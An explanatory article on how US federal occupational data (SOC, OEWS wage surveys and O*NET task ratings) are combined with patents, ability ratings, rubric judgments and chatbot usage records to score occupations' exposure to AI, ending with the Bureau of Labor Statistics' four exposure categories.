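# US federal occupational data and the measurement of AI exposure

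## What occupational data does the US government collect, and how do the sets fit together?

AI exposure is the degree to which artificial intelligence could do or help with the work of an occupation. Researchers have estimated it for nearly every US occupation, and most of their estimates use the same three federal products. The Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) is the government's list of occupations. The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) survey, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), estimates how many jobs each occupation has and what they pay. O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, is a Labor Department database of the tasks, abilities, skills and working conditions of each occupation. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviews 19 core studies of AI's impact on work, 16 of which used O*NET data.

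Exposure research needs all three. Without a fixed list of occupations, "analyst" can mean one thing in a wage table and another in a list of tasks. Researchers also need a description of the work in each occupation, because they can't compare a job title alone with what software can do. To turn the occupations' scores into a national figure, they need to weight each score by the number of people who hold the job.

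The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) that AI exposure does not imply job loss, productivity gains, wage effects or any probability of automation. Exposure is scored by occupation, so a bookkeeper at a firm that has never bought an AI product has the same score as one who uses a chatbot every day, although their firms differ in adoption. Automation means that a machine does the task itself, whereas people could continue to do much of the exposed work, but faster. Whether anyone then loses a job depends on other factors, such as whether customers buy more bookkeeping when it becomes cheaper.

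The Bureau also separates theoretical exposure, a judgment of what AI could do, from observed exposure, which researchers estimate by matching records of AI use to O*NET tasks or work activities. Observed exposure still does not directly measure how AI is used in the workplace. A chatbot conversation about ledgers may come from a bookkeeper, a student or a café owner.

### The list of occupations

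The Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) is a standard of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) chairs the committee that revises it. The current edition, from 2018, has four levels: 23 major groups, 98 minor groups, 459 broad occupations and 867 detailed occupations (BLS, *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification*, 2024).

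Each occupation has a six-digit code that shows its place in the classification. Survey researchers, who design and run opinion polls and questionnaires, have the code 19-3022. The first two digits place them in major group 19, the life, physical and social science occupations. The third digit marks the minor group (social scientists and related workers), the next two the broad occupation, and the last one the detailed occupation.

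Earlier editions came out in 2000 and 2010, and the next should take effect in 2028. The Office of Management and Budget opened the review for that edition on June 12, 2024 with a request for public comment. It said it intended to keep the classification's principles and major groups, and it asked whether to add occupations for care workers and change the category for public safety telecommunicators, who answer emergency calls. A second notice will carry the committee's recommendations, but the schedule in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision* does not yet give a date for it. The final structure should follow in 2027. Until then, any kind of job that has appeared since 2018 has to go in an existing category, sometimes a residual one whose title ends in "all other".

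### The count of jobs and wages

OEWS surveys employers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) draws the sample from about 8.7 million nonfarm establishments (individual workplaces) that file unemployment insurance reports with their states. BLS sorts them by area, industry, ownership and size, and gives larger workplaces a better chance of selection, according to the design chapter of its *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* handbook. The very largest are certain to be selected once every three years. Each May and November, BLS and the state workforce agencies contact a new panel of 186,000 to 189,000 establishments.

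The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) pools six survey panels because one would be too small to support estimates for about 830 occupations in some 530 local areas. According to its *Technical Notes for May 2025 OEWS Estimates*, the May 2025 figures combine every panel from November 2022 to May 2025. The six panels cover 1.1 million establishments, whose workers make up about 55 percent of national employment, and roughly two thirds of those establishments responded.

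A statistical model predicts the mix of occupations and wages at each workplace that did not answer or that BLS never asked. It uses a pool of similar workplaces that did answer, usually ten, and gives most weight to the closest matches. BLS takes each workplace's total employment from recent unemployment insurance records and adjusts the older wage reports to the reference date. The total headcount is therefore up to date, but its breakdown by occupation can be based on answers that are two and a half years old.

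The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes an employment estimate for each occupation, along with mean hourly and annual wages and wages at several percentiles, including the median. It also publishes relative standard errors, which indicate the likely sampling error, for the employment and mean wage figures. Wages are straight-time gross pay, including tips, commissions and production bonuses but excluding overtime, shift differentials and the cost of benefits.

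OEWS does not cover all American workers. It omits the self-employed, owners and partners in unincorporated firms, household workers and unpaid family workers. It also omits the military occupations, which form one of the 23 major groups, and most of agriculture. If the 84.7 million sampled jobs are about 55 percent of the total, the survey describes about 154 million jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), which include self-employed workers such as freelance illustrators and translators, start from 170.3 million jobs in 2025.

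The Bureau of Labor Statistics has long cautioned against comparing successive years of OEWS data, as one might do to look for a change after a new technology arrived. An edition of its *Frequently Asked Questions* archived in 2017 says the pooling method "limits the usefulness" of the data for time series analysis, and *OEWS Wages*, a guide from California EDD, the state agency that handles the survey there, says that comparing one period with another "is not encouraged". The May 2024 and May 2025 estimates, for example, share four of their six panels, so a sudden drop in hiring for one occupation would show up only gradually.

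Changes of method add to the difficulty. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' history of the survey, a new edition of the SOC takes three years to work through the pooled panels. The estimates for May 2019 and May 2020 therefore use a hybrid of the 2010 and 2018 codes, including some combinations of occupations that exist in neither edition. The Bureau then adopted its current estimation model with the May 2021 estimates. Its *New estimation methodology* partly repairs that break by providing recalculated research estimates for 2015 to 2020. If the 2028 codes take as long to adopt as the 2018 codes did, the first estimates to use only the new codes will be those for about May 2031.

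### The description of the work

The Employment and Training Administration, a Labor Department agency separate from BLS, sponsors the O*NET database, and the National Center for O*NET Development builds it. O*NET also differs in purpose from a statistical survey. According to an O*NET filing to the Office of Management and Budget, its estimates help distinguish occupations but will not necessarily capture subtler differences between jobs in different industries.

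Most of O*NET's core information comes from people who do the work. The survey contractor, RTI International, samples workplaces from a commercial list of roughly 18 million, then samples employees within them. It uses OEWS data to work out which industries employ which occupations. The survey targets industries that together employ at least half of an occupation's workers, rather than every industry where the occupation appears. A few bricklayers work in hospitals, for instance, but hospital staff found it odd to be asked about them, and the interviewers lost credibility by asking. To check whether partial coverage skews the results, O*NET staff took 18 occupations with at least 80 percent coverage, reduced it to 50 percent and compared the estimates. The differences were small and showed no systematic direction.

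The survey aims for 20 completed responses to each of three questionnaires per occupation, and may stop sampling once at least 15 are expected. That is a small number for an occupation with a million members. It is enough to give a reasonable picture of typical work, but not of how much the work varies between employers.

O*NET uses occupational experts where workers are scarce or hard to reach. An expert must have worked in the occupation for at least a year, have five years' experience as a worker, trainer or supervisor, and have had contact with the occupation in the past six months. The program has relied more on experts as response rates among employers and employees have fallen.

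O*NET collects new data from workers and experts slowly. Its *Office of Management and Budget Clearance* page lists between 78 and 101 occupations a year with such data from 2020 to 2025. At that pace, updating the whole database takes about ten years. The August 2026 release was much larger, and O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) reports new worker or expert data for 208 occupations. Other parts of the profiles change more often, because O*NET also draws on job postings, analysts' ratings and machine learning. In December 2025 it updated its work styles data for 891 occupations with a method that combined AI and expert judgment. A recent version of the database may therefore still have old task ratings for a given occupation. Each task statement carries its own date, which shows how recent it is. NCDA's *U.S. DOL seeks input to inform modernization efforts for CareerOneStop and O*NET* (2026) reported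 that the Employment and Training Administration had begun to consider broader changes and asked for public input on modernizing the program in July 2026.

Exposure research uses the task statements most. Each is a single sentence describing a piece of work in one occupation. Version 30.2, from February 2026, has 923 occupations with data and 18,796 occupation-task pairs, or about 20 tasks per occupation. The August 2026 version has 18,838 pairs. Workers and experts rate the tasks on relevance, importance and frequency, with frequency measured on a seven-step scale from yearly or less to hourly or more.

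O*NET's *Task Statements* file uses two of those ratings to classify tasks. A task is core if its relevance is at least 67 percent and its mean importance is at least 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 5. All other rated tasks are supplemental, including any that only a minority of respondents perform, however important those tasks are to them. None of the ratings measures how long a task takes. A daily task might take five minutes or most of the afternoon, so researchers who want to know how much of a job AI could affect have to assume how the ratings translate into time.

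O*NET also describes occupations by 52 abilities, such as oral comprehension, finger dexterity and static strength. These are traits of the worker, and the same 52 apply to every occupation. Each ability has one rating for importance and another for the level the work demands. The abilities file in version 30.3 has 92,976 rows, which is 52 abilities times two scales times 894 occupations, so about 30 of the 923 occupations have no ability ratings. Some exposure measures start from abilities and others from tasks, and this alone can make their results differ.

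Each task belongs to exactly one occupation, which makes it harder to compare occupations by their tasks. If two occupations both involve interviewing members of the public, the database has a separate sentence about it for each. To connect such tasks, occupational analysts link each one to one or more of 2,087 detailed work activities, which many occupations can share. These are grouped into 332 intermediate activities, and those into 41 general ones. The more general levels make it easier to match a record of AI use to a kind of work, but they give less detail about who does that work and how.

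### One occupation through the chain

O*NET codes add two digits, after a point, to the six-digit SOC code. The O*NET code for survey researchers is 19-3022.00. Their task 7550 is conducting surveys and collecting data through interviews, questionnaires, focus groups, opinion polls and literature reviews. O*NET lists it as a core task, in an entry dated August 2025 and based on 26 workers' responses. A researcher measuring AI exposure would judge whether AI could help with this and each of the occupation's other tasks, then combine the judgments into a score.

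Removing the last two digits of the O*NET code gives 19-3022, the code under which OEWS publishes the occupation's employment and median wage. This match between codes is the crosswalk, and for survey researchers it is one to one. The result is a set of task judgments beside a single employment figure and a single wage, both for the whole occupation. OEWS does not count the survey researchers who perform task 7550 or report a wage for that part of the job.

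Other occupations match less neatly because O*NET adds a finer level to the federal list, as the labor-market data company Lightcast explains in its guide *US O*NET-SOC Occupation taxonomy (O*NET)*. For example, customs and border protection officers have the O*NET code 33-3051.04, while police and sheriff's patrol officers have 33-3051.00. Both shorten to 33-3051, and OEWS publishes one employment estimate and one median wage for that code.

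The OEWS figure for 33-3051 covers both patrol officers and customs officers but doesn't give the number in each group, so anyone who scores the two separately must then combine the scores without knowing how to weight them. Suppose patrol officers scored 0.2 and customs officers 0.4. A plain average would be 0.3, but if nine in ten of the officers were on patrol, the correct average would be 0.22.

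OEWS also combines some occupations. In May 2017 BLS replaced 21 detailed occupations with broader ones or with its own combinations because employers' answers weren't detailed enough to tell similar jobs apart, and it still combines some occupations today. Where it does so, several SOC codes with separate O*NET descriptions share one headcount. To join scores based on the 2010 SOC to current employment data, researchers need another crosswalk to the 2018 codes, and they again have to choose the weights for occupations that split or merged between editions.

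## How do researchers turn these data into AI exposure scores?

O*NET's task statements and ability ratings describe work, so to measure AI exposure, researchers have to match them with separate evidence about AI. That evidence has come from patents, surveys on how AI applications relate to human abilities, and judgments of how much time a language model could save. All these methods are still in use, but their scores measure different things.

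### Patents matched to tasks

Patent titles and task statements both tend to name an action and the thing acted on, so Webb (2019) compared the two in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*. He used a language-processing program to extract verb-noun pairs from the titles of AI patents and from O*NET's task statements. He grouped nouns of related meaning, so "diagnose disease" from a patent title would match "diagnose condition", which a physician's task might yield. According to Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*, he compiled 8,000 pairs from a pool of 16,400 patents.

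A task's score rises with how often its pairs appear among the AI patents. Webb averaged the task scores within each occupation, using weights from O*NET. This method removes one source of opinion, because nobody has to judge whether AI can do the work. But a patent shows only that somebody thought an invention was worth protecting. A hundred patents for diagnosing disease would raise the scores of physicians' tasks even if none of the inventions worked in a clinic.

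Because the method needs only text, Webb could run it on older technologies and compare the scores with changes in jobs between 1980 and 2010. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure to robots was associated with employment shares 9 to 18 percent lower and wages 8 to 14 percent lower. For software, employment shares were 7 to 11 percent lower and wages 2 to 6 percent lower. Word overlap therefore identified occupations that later shrank. It is harder to say how much of the decline these technologies caused, because many factory jobs also faced competition from imports in those decades.

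Webb could not have derived these declines from theory alone. In his model, an occupation consists of several tasks, and when a machine takes one over, the occupation needs less labor for the same output. But the output also becomes cheaper, so customers may buy more of it, which raises demand for labor in the remaining tasks. If software halved the hours a radiologist spends on each scan and hospitals then ordered three times as many scans, radiologists would have more work than before. Liu and Papanikolaou (2025) likewise describe the net effect of labor-saving technologies as ambiguous, because these technologies replace labor in some tasks but can also raise productivity and shift workers toward complementary tasks.

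Webb found that AI, unlike robots and software, is directed at high-skilled tasks. He estimated that AI would narrow the gap between wages at the 90th and 10th percentiles and leave the top 1 percent unaffected. This estimate relies on both the exposure scores and the assumption that AI will replace labor over the long run, as robots and software did. The scores are also a poor guide to what today's chatbots can do, because the patents he used concern supervised learning, in which a program learns from labeled examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error.

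Researchers have since applied the same approach to newer patents. Kim, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations*, linked job tasks to 3,237 US AI patents from 2015 to 2022 and calculated how disruptive each patent was. Other researchers match tasks to other kinds of text. Putka and colleagues describe a method by Hampole and colleagues (2025), who collected AI applications from the résumés of people who had developed or deployed them at particular firms. They converted these descriptions and about 20,000 O*NET tasks into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then measured how close each application was to each task. Their scores are therefore based on AI that firms have put to use, whereas a patented invention may never be used.

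### AI applications linked to abilities

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, Industry, and Geographic Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, started from the 52 abilities that O*NET rates across occupations. They took ten AI applications from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that tracked progress in AI. The applications cover games (abstract strategy games and real-time video games), images (recognition, generation and answering questions about them), text (translation, language modeling and reading comprehension) and audio (recognition of speech and of instrumental tracks). People on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, then rated how closely each application relates to each ability.

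For each ability j, the researchers add up its ten relatedness scores to get the ability's exposure, Aⱼ. Each occupation k then receives a weighted average of these exposures, called its AI Occupational Exposure (AIOE):

AIOEₖ = Σⱼ (Aⱼ × Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ) ÷ Σⱼ (Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ)

Here Lⱼₖ is the ability's prevalence in the occupation, which corresponds to O*NET's rating of the level the work demands, and Iⱼₖ is the ability's importance. The researchers scale the two so that they count equally. Suppose a job used only oral comprehension, with an exposure of 6, and manual dexterity, with an exposure of 2. If prevalence times importance were 0.8 for comprehension and 0.2 for dexterity, the job would score 5.2. It would score 2.8 if the weights were reversed.

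An index built this way can distinguish between jobs that have similar physical demands but different mental ones. *Occupational Exposure to AI* (Seamans, 2024) compares surgeons with slaughterers and meat packers. Both cut tissue and need steady, dexterous hands, but surgeons also rely on deductive reasoning and on noticing when something is wrong. Surgeons are at the 52nd percentile of the index, while slaughterers and meat packers are at the 2nd.

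The index cannot show which of a surgeon's tasks AI could help with, or how much time it might save. A score of 5.2 has meaning only in comparison with other occupations' scores, since it is not a share of anything. Oddly, the index also gives reasoning more weight in a job that demands exceptional reasoning than in one that demands a moderate amount. The first job will therefore usually score higher, even though exceptional reasoning may be harder for AI to achieve.

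The ratings seem fairly stable. Seamans reports that, for each of nine applications, the answers of people with graduate degrees correlated at 0.96 or more with those of the full sample. For people who worked in computer science or engineering, the correlations ranged from 0.87 to 0.96. Including these groups in the full sample raises the correlations, and people can agree with one another and still be wrong about AI.

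After ChatGPT appeared, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, set the weight of every application except language modeling to zero. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.979, but the top of the ranking, which newspapers are most likely to report, changed a great deal. Genetic counselors, financial examiners and actuaries led the original list, while telemarketers led the new one. College teachers of various subjects made up 14 of the new top 20 occupations, up from one.

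Telemarketers also show why the researchers chose the word "exposure". The index gives the same score whether a language model would suggest replies to a telemarketer during a call or a bot would make the call instead. Analysts who want to distinguish these cases need another measure. According to Putka and colleagues, the consulting firm PwC combined the index in 2025 with an International Monetary Fund measure of how far AI complements each occupation. In *AI and Jobs*, Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) used the original index to look for signs of upheaval in the labor market.

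### Time saved on each task

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) went back to tasks and asked whether a large language model could at least halve the time a person needs, with no loss of quality. They applied their rubric to O*NET's 19,265 tasks and 2,087 detailed work activities. The approach builds on work by Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), whose raters used 23 criteria to judge whether machine learning suited each activity. Two of the four authors of the 2023 paper worked at OpenAI, which makes such models, and a third had a joint affiliation there.

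| Rating | Condition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No exposure (E0) | Neither the model nor software built on it would halve the time at equal quality | Repairing equipment after an inspection |
| Direct exposure (E1) | The model alone could at least halve the time | Translating text, writing code, summarizing a medium-length document |
| Tool-dependent exposure (E2) | The model alone could not, but further software built around it could | Searching an organization's records, summarizing very long documents |

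The raters had to imagine a worker of average expertise with a laptop. Quality counted as equal if the recipient would not notice or care that a model had helped. Tasks that need a lot of human interaction, such as in-person demonstrations, counted as unexposed. The raters gave tasks that need image capabilities a separate label, but the researchers merged them with the tool-dependent group for analysis.

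Eloundou and colleagues call the 50 percent threshold somewhat arbitrary. They set it high partly because they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates. A task that AI could make only 30 percent faster therefore counts as unexposed, even if people do it all day. The rubric also describes a model that can take in about 2,000 words and has no access to recent facts. Current chatbots can search the web and read far longer documents, so many tasks that needed extra software in 2023 no longer do.

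The researchers use the labels to calculate three scores for each occupation. α is the weighted share of its tasks with direct exposure (E1). β adds the tool-dependent tasks (E2) at half weight, because the software takes further investment, and ζ adds them at full weight. Based on the human ratings, the averages across occupations are 0.14 for α, 0.30 for β and 0.46 for ζ.

The human labels came from the researchers and from contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They labeled every detailed work activity but only some of the tasks, and the researchers passed the activity labels down to the tasks. This can mislabel tasks because one activity can cover very different work. For example, "execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier who cashes checks in person and an online merchant who emails a confirmation. Most raters did not know which occupations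 an activity belonged to. The researchers collected extra labels where the disagreements were large.

GPT-4 rated every task separately, using a prompt that the researchers had adjusted to bring its answers closer to a set of human labels. On direct exposure, it agreed with the human raters 80.8 percent of the time, but both gave that label to only about 15 percent of tasks, so random labeling at that rate would have produced about 75 percent agreement. The correlation was 0.22. These figures imply that GPT-4 gave the direct label to only about a third of the tasks that humans had given it to. For ζ, which ignores the difference between direct and tool-dependent exposure, agreement was 82.1 percent, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance, and the correlation was 0.65. GPT-4 and the human raters were much closer on whether language models could help at all than on whether the help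 would need extra software.

Slightly rewording the rubric also changed GPT-4's labels for about a quarter of tasks and lowered the average β across occupations from 0.33 to 0.26. The researchers present the human ratings as their main results but treat neither those nor GPT-4's as the truth.

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations, and say that good labels would require people who do the work or know it in depth. Shao and colleagues (2025) later took a step in that direction, according to Putka and colleagues, by asking workers how much they wanted AI to automate 844 O*NET tasks and having AI experts separately rate whether the technology could do them. More fundamentally, Eloundou and colleagues write that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if a list of tasks does not capture a job.

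Their scores overlap only partly with the older ones. Webb's scores, the ability-based index, measures of routine work and other earlier indices together explained roughly 60 to 70 percent of the variation in the new scores between occupations. The ability-based index contributed little once the others were included. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues had already used several indices side by side in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2022), noting that each makes different assumptions about what AI can do. Exposure to AI tends to rise with skill or pay across the methods, and this shared pattern is more useful than any single ranking to an economist asking whether AI resembles earlier automation.

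### From task ratings to a share of the workforce

An invented occupation, grants coordinator, shows how task ratings become an exposure score. It has four core tasks and two supplemental ones. Eloundou and colleagues give a core task twice the weight of a supplemental one and make the weights add up to 1, so each core task counts for 0.2 and each supplemental task for 0.1.

| Task | Type | Weight | Rating |
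|---|---|---|---|
| Draft letters to applicants | Core | 0.2 | Direct |
| Search the foundation's files for past grants | Core | 0.2 | Tool-dependent |
| Summarize very long applications | Core | 0.2 | Tool-dependent |
| Check applications against recent news | Core | 0.2 | Tool-dependent |
| Edit the newsletter | Supplemental | 0.1 | Direct |
| Set up the room for board meetings | Supplemental | 0.1 | No exposure |

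The two direct tasks give α = 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The tool-dependent tasks have a total weight of 0.6, so β = 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6 and ζ = 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9.

The researchers count workers by matching the scores to Bureau of Labor Statistics employment figures through a crosswalk. If there are 100,000 grants coordinators, the count of workers with scores above one half includes none of them under α and all of them under β or ζ. Changing a single label can also remove them all from a count. If a rater decided that software could not usefully check applications against the news, β would fall to exactly 0.5. The coordinators would then drop out of a count of workers with "over half" their tasks exposed, but stay in a count of those with "at least 50%". Eloundou and colleagues use both phrases for the same result.

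The paper estimates that about 19 percent of US workers are in occupations with at least half their tasks exposed, and 80 percent are in occupations with at least a tenth exposed. Both figures use β, which counts a tool-dependent task as half exposed, so they are not literal counts of tasks. An occupation made up entirely of tool-dependent tasks has a β of 0.5, as does one in which half the tasks are directly exposed and the rest are not exposed at all.

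The paper's employment totals also seem too high. Its breakdown of workers by the preparation their jobs require adds up to about 203 million people, far more than the roughly 154 million jobs that OEWS covers today. This is probably due to the crosswalk between O*NET occupations and SOC codes. Where several O*NET occupations share one SOC code, each may have received the code's full headcount, which would give too much weight to the occupations that O*NET divides most finely.

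The choice of score matters far more. Using the human ratings, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 3 percent of workers are in occupations with over half their tasks exposed under α, and 49 percent under ζ. The 2024 version of *GPTs are GPTs*, published in *Science*, gives shares of 1.8 percent and just over 46 percent of jobs. Almost all of the difference between the two scores comes from tasks for which a language model would need additional software. Daniel Rock, one of the four authors, said in a radio interview reported by Knowledge at Wharton that such cases also require retraining and changes in how firms operate, and that the effect on the labor market "will take a while."

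## How are usage-based scores and the government's own AI categories built?

A task can have a high theoretical rating even if nobody uses AI for it. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorizing drug refills as directly exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) report in *Labor market impacts of AI* that they have not observed Anthropic's AI model, Claude, doing it. To find out which tasks people use AI for, Anthropic and Microsoft have matched records of conversations with their chatbots to O*NET.

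### Claude use matched to tasks

Anthropic began with about one million conversations from free and paid individual accounts. Clio, an automated tool designed to protect users' privacy, matched each conversation with an O*NET task. Counting the matches shows how Claude's use is spread across tasks, but scoring an occupation takes further steps.

Massenkoff and McCrory calculate that score from Claude use in August and November 2025, including both chatbot conversations and requests that other companies' software sends automatically. When several O*NET tasks mean almost the same thing, they split the count among those tasks. They treat a task as covered only if it has enough work-related use and a rating of at least 0.5 from Eloundou and colleagues, which means direct or tool-dependent exposure. A covered task counts in full if people hand the work over to Claude (automation) and half if they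 work on it together with Claude (augmentation). The occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by each task's estimated share of working time.

The invented grants coordinator shows how this works, if the task weights used earlier now stand for shares of working time.

| Task | Share of time | Claude use | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft letters to applicants | 0.2 | Augmentation | 0.10 |
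| Search the foundation's files | 0.2 | Automation | 0.20 |
| Summarize very long applications | 0.2 | Augmentation | 0.10 |
| Check applications against recent news | 0.2 | Too little to count | 0 |
| Edit the newsletter | 0.1 | Augmentation | 0.05 |
| Set up the room for board meetings | 0.1 | Any amount | 0 |

The observed exposure is 0.45, compared with a β of 0.6. If a few more people asked Claude to check applications against the news, that task could pass the minimum and raise the score to 0.55.

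Eloundou and colleagues' rubric, by contrast, gave no exposure to setting up the room, so this task adds nothing to observed exposure even if coordinators everywhere start using Claude to book the room, order lunch and plan the seating. The same applies to every task that the raters considered unexposed in 2023. Observed exposure can therefore be used to identify tasks rated as exposed for which people don't use AI, but not exposed tasks that the raters missed.

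So far the rule excludes little traffic, because tasks rated zero account for only 3 percent of Claude use. But use is very uneven across tasks. The ten most common made up 24 percent of use on Claude.ai in November 2025, according to Anthropic. The excluded 3 percent could be spread over many tasks in occupations that rarely use Claude, where excluding those tasks would change the scores more.

Computer programmers have the highest score, at 75 percent, and data entry keyers have 67 percent. For computer and mathematical occupations, Massenkoff and McCrory estimate observed exposure at 33 percent and theoretical exposure at 94 percent. Programmers rank first partly because Claude is popular for coding, and usage data from another company's model might produce a different ranking. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, are in occupations with a score of zero. Some of them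 may use Claude, but too rarely for any of their tasks to reach the minimum.

Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that every step involves judgment, such as how much use is enough and how much less augmentation should count than automation. They tried many alternatives and found that the ranking of occupations hardly changed. This is good evidence for the ranking, but a figure such as 75 percent still depends on the weights they chose.

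### Copilot use matched to work activities

Microsoft's researchers match conversations to O*NET's intermediate work activities instead of its tasks. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses about 100,000 US conversations with the free chatbot Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. For each one, the language model GPT-4o summarized what the user wanted and, separately, what the chatbot did. Someone who asks how to fix a printer, for instance, wants to repair equipment, while the chatbot's activity is closer to giving technical advice.

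The researchers then ranked the 332 activities by their similarity to each summary and used GPT-4o to check which ones matched, 20 at a time. When a conversation matched several activities, they divided it equally among those activities. On average, a conversation matched about three activities for the user's goal and six for the chatbot's actions.

An activity counts toward an occupation's score only if it makes up at least 0.05 percent of use. For all activities j that pass this threshold, the score of occupation i is:

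aᵢ = Σⱼ (cⱼ × sⱼ × wᵢⱼ)

Here cⱼ is the share of conversations in which the chatbot completed the user's task, and sⱼ is the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. The weight wᵢⱼ is the activity's importance in the occupation, based on O*NET's task ratings. An activity with a completion rate of 0.8, a scope of 0.5 and a weight of 0.25 would add 0.1 to the score. The researchers average two scores, one based on users' goals and the other on the chatbot's actions. The second score excludes physical tasks.

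This method doesn't use the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, so an activity can count even if they thought AI could not help with it. The scores still correlate with those ratings at 0.73 when weighted by employment. This supports the ratings more strongly than a similar result from Massenkoff and McCrory would, because their measure uses the ratings.

The formula does not reflect the uncertainty in the matching. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, two people labeling the same conversations agreed at 0.51, and people agreed with the automated labels at 0.40. Tomlinson and colleagues attribute this to unclear boundaries between activities. A language model also judged whether the chatbot had completed each task, but its judgments correlated at more than 0.75 with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

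The conversations come from a free public chatbot, so many of the users may not have been at work. If students often ask for help gathering information, scores can rise for all occupations that involve that activity. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) partly addresses this by looking at the same kinds of activities in M365 Copilot Chat, Microsoft's chatbot for workplaces. Writing and editing made up more than 20 percent of what users there wanted to do.

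### Asking workers instead

Chat records cover only people who use AI. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) presents two indexes based on a survey that also includes non-users. One is the share of workers in each occupation who use generative AI for their job, and the other is the share of people performing a task who use it for that task.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 5,000 US adults for a paper with the same title, in each of four rounds from August 2025 to May 2026. Employed respondents named their occupation and saw the ten detailed work activities most important to it, according to O*NET. They marked the activities they performed, and AI users then marked those for which they regularly used AI. In May 2026, 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their job. Over the four rounds, the share by occupation ranged from 87 percent for computer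 and information research scientists to 5 percent for animal caretakers.

These rates are not comparable with shares of chatbot traffic, because the number of chats about a task depends on how many people do it, what share of them use AI and how many chats each use takes. If ten times as many people wrote reports as drafted contracts, and the other two figures were the same for both tasks, writing reports would generate ten times as many chats.

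A chatbot company also usually doesn't know the user's occupation. When an economics professor asks for help with analyzing data, the request would fall under researching topics in an area of expertise on O*NET's list. A program that classifies the request from the chat alone may choose data analysis instead, which O*NET doesn't list for economics professors, so the chat is counted toward other occupations. In an extreme case from OpenAI's data, editing written material accounts for 15 percent of ChatGPT use but is a listed activity in the occupations of only 2.4 percent of workers, because O*NET usually treats editing as part of a larger activity, such as preparing reports.

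Bick and colleagues compared how AI use is divided among the 332 intermediate activities in each source. The survey's shares correlated at 0.34 with Anthropic's and 0.10 with Microsoft's, while the two companies' shares correlated at only 0.08 with each other. A few activities with huge shares in the chat data caused most of the disagreement. The companies' rankings of the activities agreed much more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.62. These extremes should distort the companies' exposure scores less than the raw shares, because both scores require a minimum level of use and give no extra credit for traffic far above it. But the thresholds can't correct for chats credited to the wrong occupation.

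Survey respondents may not realize that a writing suggestion in their email program comes from AI, so the researchers treat their figures as a lower bound. The survey also misses any use of AI outside the ten listed activities. But unlike chat records, it allows researchers to compare exposure scores with AI use across occupations. Depending on the measure, the scores explained between 5 and 53 percent of the variation in use. Clerical and administrative workers tended to use AI less than their scores would predict, perhaps because of rules on confidential data or a lack of technical skills.

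### The government's four categories

On August 27, 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published AI exposure categories for all 831 detailed occupations in its employment projections, mainly to help people plan careers. It built the categories by combining five existing sources, none of which includes the St. Louis Fed's survey. It did not rate tasks or collect records of AI use itself.

Three of the five sources are theoretical: the ability-based index by Felten and colleagues, the task scores by Eloundou and colleagues, and *Generative AI and Firm Values* by Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues. The last of these used GPT-3.5 Turbo to apply Eloundou and colleagues' rubric to O*NET tasks. The other two sources are the Claude and Copilot measures. The five are not fully independent, because all of them use O*NET and three depend on the Eloundou rubric. Massenkoff and McCrory also use its ratings,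 to decide which tasks can count.

The Bureau first matched each source's occupations to its own list, which is based on the 2018 SOC. It then replaced the scores with percentile ranks. An occupation's rank is the share of occupations with a strictly lower score, so a rank of 0.8 means it scored higher than 80 percent of them. Eloundou and colleagues give each occupation six scores (α, β and ζ, each from human ratings and from GPT-4 ratings), and the Bureau used the median of the six ranks.

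Ranks make it possible to combine a share of tasks with an ability index that has no natural unit. They also remove most of the dispute over whether to use α or ζ, because raising every occupation's score by the same amount leaves the ranks unchanged. But ranks discard the distances between scores. For example, all occupations with zero observed exposure to Claude have a rank of 0, so if they made up a quarter of the list, an occupation scoring barely above zero would have a rank of 0.25.

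Not every source covers every occupation. Five sources and 831 occupations make 4,155 possible values, of which 3,944 were available. The Bureau estimated the other 211 from each occupation's ranks in the remaining sources and its SOC major group. These estimates make up 5 percent of the total, but they are concentrated in 75 occupations, which are missing an average of almost three of their five values. Their categories are therefore much less certain than the rest.

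Next, the Bureau calculated each occupation's median theoretical rank and median observed rank. Suppose an occupation had theoretical ranks of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and observed ranks of 0.8 and 0.5. Its theoretical median would be 0.7, and its observed median would be 0.65, the average of the only two observed ranks. The theoretical median gives some protection against a single outlier, since raising the highest rank from 0.9 to 1 would not change it. Any change in the Claude or Copilot rank would change the observed median, so it has no such protection.

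Finally, a clustering algorithm grouped occupations with similar pairs of medians into four categories: low, moderate, high and very high. The categories had no preset cutoffs, so an occupation near a boundary could change category because other occupations' scores changed. TechInformed reports that 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total, are in the very high category. They include customer service representatives and web developers.

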